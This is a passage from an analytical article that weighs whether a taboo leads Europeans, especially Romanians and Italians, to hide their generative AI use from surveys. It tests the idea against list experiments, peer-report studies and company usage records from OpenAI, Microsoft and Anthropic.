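where *h* is the share of users who deny it. Taboo can explain a gap between two countries only if *h* differs between them. If a fifth of users denied it everywhere, true use would be about 60% in Denmark and 22% in Romania. The gap would then be 38 percentage points, even wider than the 31 points that Eurostat reports.

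For Romanians to use generative AI as much as Danes, far more of them would have to hide it. Even if every Danish user told the truth, the share of Romanian users in denial would be

1 − 17.8 / 48.4 = 0.63

or 63%. If a tenth of Danish users also hid their use, it would be 67%.

To explain the low rates in Romania and Italy, the taboo would also have to cover private use, though Markeviciute thinks Europeans are more relaxed about admitting that. Private use in both countries is between 50% and 60% of the EU rate. In Italy, use for work is 62% as common as private use, close to the EU ratio of 60%, so Italians do not seem especially reluctant to admit using AI at work. The Romanian ratio is only 35%. A taboo at work could explain that, but so could a shortage of jobs done at a computer.

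### Why people hide AI use from colleagues

People have reasons not to disclose that they use AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments in which participants judged professors, managers, designers, investment funds and others. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a University of Arizona news story. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%.

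Milder wording, such as a note that a human had reviewed the AI's output, did not prevent the loss of trust. The loss was smaller among participants who liked technology. Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use, so people benefit from hiding it only if they are unlikely to be found out.

These experiments show why a designer might not tell a client about using AI, but not that she would lie about it to a statistical institute, which isn't deciding whether to hire her. Lucau and colleagues also point out that the disclosure research they reviewed used American, Dutch and British samples, so it cannot show whether the penalty is larger in Romania than in Denmark.

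Stigma may also stop people from using AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment on an online work platform, reports that evaluators penalized a worker slightly more for following three more AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer. Workers made poorer use of the AI when they knew that others could see them relying on it. If stigma works this way in some countries, their low survey figures are correct because people there are avoiding AI rather than hiding their use of it.

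Interviews suggest that people who hide their AI use from those around them may still tell a researcher about it. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) reports interviews with 19 computing students, most of whom said they hid their AI use from classmates and instructors. One described switching browser tabs when a professor came near.

Freelancers in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) made a similar distinction. Sixteen of them (39%) told clients about AI only if asked, and three (7%) said they would not disclose it at all. Eurostat's interviewers do ask, so people like those sixteen might report their use. But people willing to discuss AI with researchers may be more open than others, and neither study can show how many people refused to take part because they wanted to hide their AI use.

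### Comparing people with their peers

Researchers can look for hidden use by asking people about others as well as themselves, since people may report use by a friend that they would not admit to themselves. Yier Ling and two colleagues at the University of Chicago did this in an anonymous survey of 338 undergraduates there. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, 60% said they used AI, but 90% believed that the average student did.

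Alex Imas, one of the researchers, thinks the true share is closer to 90%, though he concedes that they have no record of actual use to check this against (Chicago Booth Review, *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, 2025). The University of Chicago reports that students in a follow-up survey mostly attributed the gap to shame and the fear of seeming incompetent. Their answers are opinions about other students' motives, so they are weak evidence of what the first group had hidden.

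The two percentages may measure different things. If 60% of students use AI and every student knows this, they can all truthfully say that the average student uses AI, because most do. A survey would then find that 60% of students use AI themselves and 100% say the average student does, even though nobody hid anything.

The students' answers about frequency are harder to explain in this way. Students most often said they used AI zero to one day a week, but their median estimate for their peers was four to five days. But students may overestimate how much their peers use AI, just as they overestimate how much their peers drink. They may notice only the laptops with ChatGPT open.

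Workers in the European Central Bank's survey showed the opposite gap, reporting more AI use of their own than they expected to see in their sector even in five years' time. The Chicago study's reasoning implies that they exaggerate their own use, and Imas does expect some exaggeration where employers encourage AI. But people may just be bad at guessing what others do.

Even if 90% of the Chicago students used AI, only a third of those users would have hidden it. About twice that share of Romanian users would have to be hiding their use for Romania to match Denmark.

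### List experiments

A list experiment lets people admit to something without revealing it to the researcher. One randomly chosen group sees a list of harmless statements and reports only how many are true. Another group sees the same list with one sensitive statement added. The estimate is

share = average count with the statement − average count without it

If the averages are 1.34 and 1.20, the difference is 0.14, so the sensitive statement is true of about 14% of people. The researcher cannot tell who those people are, except when someone reports that every statement on the list is true.

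In July 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues used this method in a survey of 2,500 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada who do paid research tasks on the website Prolific (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 2026). The sensitive statement was that they had used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said yes, while the list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%.

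Chance could explain the difference. If the measured difference is accurate, about a fifth of users lied when asked directly. At the upper end of the list experiment's range, 18.7%, that share would be 40%.

People conceal outright cheating much more often. In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) used a list experiment with Vietnamese undergraduates. When asked directly, 9.6% admitted cheating with ChatGPT, but the list experiment estimated that 23.7% had, according to *Research*, an article about the study in the newsletter The Cheat Sheet. This means about 60% of those who cheated denied it. Taboo alone could explain the gap between Romania and Denmark only if Romanians hid all kinds of AI use, including asking for a recipe, at least as often as these students hid cheating.

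Cheating is easy to confuse with ordinary AI use. Newton, of Swansea University, used a modified list experiment to estimate that 22% of the British students he surveyed had cheated in 2023/24. Most of the students surveyed said they used generative AI, so many evidently admit to using it even when some uses could get them into trouble.

| Study | Who | What they might hide | Direct answer | Indirect estimate |
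|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | 338 Chicago undergraduates | Using AI | 60% | 90%, from a question about peers |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 2,500 online workers in the US, UK and Canada | Using AI on a paid study | 11.3% | 14.2% |
| Nguyen and Goto | Vietnamese undergraduates | Cheating with ChatGPT | 9.6% | 23.7% |

List experiments also have problems. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on how people adjust their answers to look good, warns that methods meant to encourage honesty can confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive. List experiments also need large samples. Sehgal and colleagues' list experiment had four times as many respondents as their direct question, yet its margin of error was wider, at about 4.5 points compared with 2.8.

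Anonymity does not help people remember their AI use, either. Sehgal and colleagues also matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records and found that 68.4% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. About 63% of the survey's respondents were weekly users too. If they behaved like the 408, at least 43% of all respondents had used ChatGPT on a study, which is three times the list experiment's estimate.

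This difference may have reasons other than shame. The 408 had completed an average of about 1,750 studies each, and AI assistance appeared in only 1% of them. Someone who asked ChatGPT a single question two years ago may have forgotten it, or may not think of it as help. Forgetting should matter less in Eurostat's survey, which covers only three months. The donors may also have used ChatGPT more than other weekly users.

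None of these studies compares EU countries, so they cannot show whether Romanians or Italians hide their AI use more than Danes do. A list experiment could show this. With about 2,000 people each in Denmark and Romania, and the precision that Sehgal and colleagues achieved, the margin of error for the difference between the countries would be about 6 points, small enough to show whether a 31-point gap is real.

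### Seeing no need, and not noticing AI

Most non-users told Eurostat that they see no need for AI, which is a simpler explanation for low reported use than a taboo on admitting it. Their answer doesn't disprove the taboo, because someone who falsely denied using ChatGPT would also have to give a reason, and "no need" is the least revealing one.

The differences between age groups are better evidence. Pupils and students have the most to fear from admitting that they use AI, yet young people report the most use. Lucau and colleagues give a rate of 44.1% for Romanians aged 16 to 24, two and a half times the national average. Pensioners, who have no teacher or employer to worry about, report the least.

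Romanians also seem willing to talk about AI. In INSCOP's telephone poll, most respondents told an interviewer that they used it regularly. Even if the sample leaned towards keen users, this result would be unlikely if there were a strong national taboo. Romanian firms also report little AI use, and their managers have no obvious reason to be embarrassed about using it.

People can also under-report their AI use because they do not notice it. Bick and colleagues give the example of the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, and for this reason they regard their survey's figures as a lower bound. Eurostat asks about creating content, so people who only read such a summary, or accept a sentence their email program suggests, would probably answer no.

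Hidden use, such as reading an AI summary in search results, probably narrows the gap between countries. Nearly everyone who is online searches the web, and most Romanians are online, so Romania's rate could come much closer to Denmark's if reading these summaries counted as use. But the rate would then reflect Google's decision to show summaries more than Romanians' decisions to use AI.

### What OpenAI's 120.4 million counts

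Company records do not depend on whether people remember or admit using AI. Markeviciute cites OpenAI's figure of 120.4 million active users in the EU in 2025. She calculates that this is roughly 26% of the population and finds that it "more or less" matches the survey results.

According to OpenAI, the figure is a monthly average for ChatGPT's search function over the six months to 30 September 2025, and "not ChatGPT use as a whole" (Kroet, 2025, *ChatGPT could face strictest set of EU rules*). It therefore excludes people who used ChatGPT only for tasks without a web search, such as writing a poem.

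OpenAI publishes the number because of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Search engines must report their average monthly "active recipients" at least every six months, and those with 45 million or more can face stricter rules, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Commission placed ChatGPT under the stricter rules on 31 August 2026, according to *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (The Irish Times, 2026).

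OpenAI reports the number on its page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, which now lists 185.6 million. Two earlier figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the April 2026 figure comes from Brandstätter's *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (2026). The last column shows each number divided by an EU population of about 450 million.

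| Period or date | Monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | 2% |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million | 9% |
| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million | 27% |
| Reported in April 2026 | 159 million | 35% |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million | 41% |

The match with Eurostat's 32.7% in 2025 is a coincidence of timing. The household survey covers roughly the first half of 2025, which overlaps two of OpenAI's reporting periods, and the share was 9% in one and 27% in the other. Many people who already used ChatGPT probably began to search with it, since the number of people using generative AI surely did not triple in half a year.

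Eurostat's rate also covers only people aged 16 to 74, about three-quarters of the EU's population. If all 120.4 million users belonged to that age group, they would make up about 36% of it, more than the share who reported using any generative AI. But some users are younger or older, and a person with separate work and home accounts may be counted twice.

Other differences lower the company's figure. It covers one function of one company's product, and it counts people who used it within a month, while Eurostat counts use within three months. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far these errors cancel out. OpenAI warns against using the number for anything except legal compliance.

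### Microsoft's estimates

Microsoft publishes country estimates of AI use that include other companies' products. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses anonymised data on the websites and apps people use on Microsoft's systems to estimate the share of working-age people who use AI tools in 147 economies. Because the data do not cover everyone's devices, the method adjusts for access to devices and for use on mobile phones.

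Microsoft (2026) reports the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. Its figures for the first quarter of 2026 were 48.6% for Norway, 48.4% for Ireland and 47.8% for France. Norway and Ireland ranked third and fourth in the world, after the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. Switzerland's figure was 37.8%, up from 34.8% in late 2025, according to Microsoft's Swiss news release.

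Microsoft and Eurostat both rank Norway first in Europe, but they differ on most of the other top countries. Within the EU, Microsoft ranks Ireland first, while Eurostat ranks Denmark first. Microsoft's report for late 2025 also named France and Spain among the leading countries. In Eurostat's survey, Spain was only 5 points above the EU average, and the Swiss were almost twice as likely as the French to use AI at work.

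Microsoft's estimates of AI use in Norway and Switzerland are also lower than the survey figures. If a taboo led people to hide their AI use from interviewers, the company's records should show more use than the surveys do. In 2025, 56% of Norwegians reported using generative AI, while Microsoft's estimate for the second half of that year was 46.4%, according to Technology Magazine's *Microsoft*. In Switzerland, the survey's 47% was about 12 points above Microsoft's figure.

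The difference in age limits makes these gaps more striking. Microsoft leaves out people aged 65 to 74, few of whom use AI, so its figures should be higher than Eurostat's, other things being equal. Without that age group, Eurostat's EU rate would be about 37% instead of 32.7%.

Microsoft may miss many users, particularly those who mostly use phones or Apple computers. Norway and Switzerland are also not the countries where Markeviciute suspects a taboo. A better test would compare the gap between survey and records in Norway with the gap in Romania or Italy. If Romanians hid their use and Norwegians did not, Microsoft's estimate for Romania would be unusually high relative to Eurostat's.

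Even that test would work only if the adjustments were equally good in both countries. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft assigns a regional average to countries where it has too little data. This mostly affects sub-Saharan Africa, but it shows that the published figures are far from a simple count.

### Anthropic's index

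Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, measures how much each country uses Claude relative to its population. Anthropic introduced the measure in September 2025:

index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of the world's working-age population

A country with 1% of the world's working-age people and 2.5% of Claude use scores 2.5. A score of 1 is the world average, which is low for a European country.

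*Claude AI Usage by Country*, a post on the software developers' site DEV Community, lists scores from a sample taken in November 2025. The table shows them beside Microsoft's estimates for early 2026 and the shares of people who said in the household survey that they used generative AI.

| Country | Claude index | Microsoft | Household survey, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 3.21 | 37.8% | 47% |
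| France | 2.66 | 47.8% | – |
| Norway | 2.43 | 48.6% | 56% |
| Ireland | 2.39 | 48.4% | 42% of internet users |
| Greece | 1.21 | – | 44.1% |

The two companies rank the first four countries in nearly opposite orders (Spearman's rank correlation of −0.8). With only four countries, a correlation at least this negative would occur by chance one time in six. The disagreement is still a reason not to treat either ranking as the true one.

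The Claude scores also conflict with the survey for Greece and Poland. Greeks are more than twice as likely as Poles to report private use of generative AI (40.9% compared with 19.1%), but Poland has the higher Claude score (1.41 compared with 1.21). Greeks may mostly use other chatbots. Claude may also appeal more to programmers and other professionals, in which case its popularity would depend more on a country's jobs than on what people do at home.

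The index also measures the amount of use, not the number of users. Suppose 40 people in one town have one conversation each with Claude, and 10 people in another town of the same size have eight each. The second town has twice the use but a quarter of the users, so it would rank higher than the first in Anthropic's index and lower in Eurostat's figures.

Anthropic (2026) found that income per person accounts for much of the difference between countries worldwide. Misra and colleagues also report a strong link between income and Microsoft's measure. Within Europe, income predicts Eurostat's ranking less well.

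Scores can change quickly. Australia scored 3.27 in November 2025. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that by the June 2026 edition it ranked first in the world, with more than six times the use its population would predict. Australians may really have increased their use of Claude, but Anthropic had also changed its method. For the June edition, *Cadences* (Anthropic, 2026), it sampled conversations every day instead of during a single week.

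### What the records leave out

Each company's records show only part of what a person does with AI. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, 76.5% of the weekly ChatGPT users who donated their histories also used another AI service more than once a month. Adding up the users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would therefore count many people more than once. Any one company's records also leave out people who use only its rivals.

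Several people can share an account, so a family with one subscription looks like a single heavy user. The recorded location can also be wrong, because some people use software that makes them appear to be in another country, and a multinational may route its employees' internet traffic through an office abroad. An employee in Romania who works for an Irish company could then be counted in Ireland.

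Anthropic's country index also leaves out some business use, because it covers only people who use Claude's own website and apps. If a Danish bank builds a customer service system on Claude, its employees' and customers' use of that system does not count towards Denmark's figure. Such use is probably most common in countries where many firms have adopted AI, so leaving it out may make Denmark's lead over Romania look smaller than it is.

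The records also contain little about who the users are, so researchers still need surveys to compare graduates of the same age in two countries. They also need surveys to ask people why they don't use AI, because conversation logs include only users.

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by asking people about their AI use and, with their consent, checking the answers against their devices. Sehgal and colleagues came close to this, and Anthropic linked survey answers to records of Claude use for *Cadences*. But the people in both studies were already known to be users. To measure a taboo, researchers would need to recruit people in several countries who say they do not use AI and check how many of them do.
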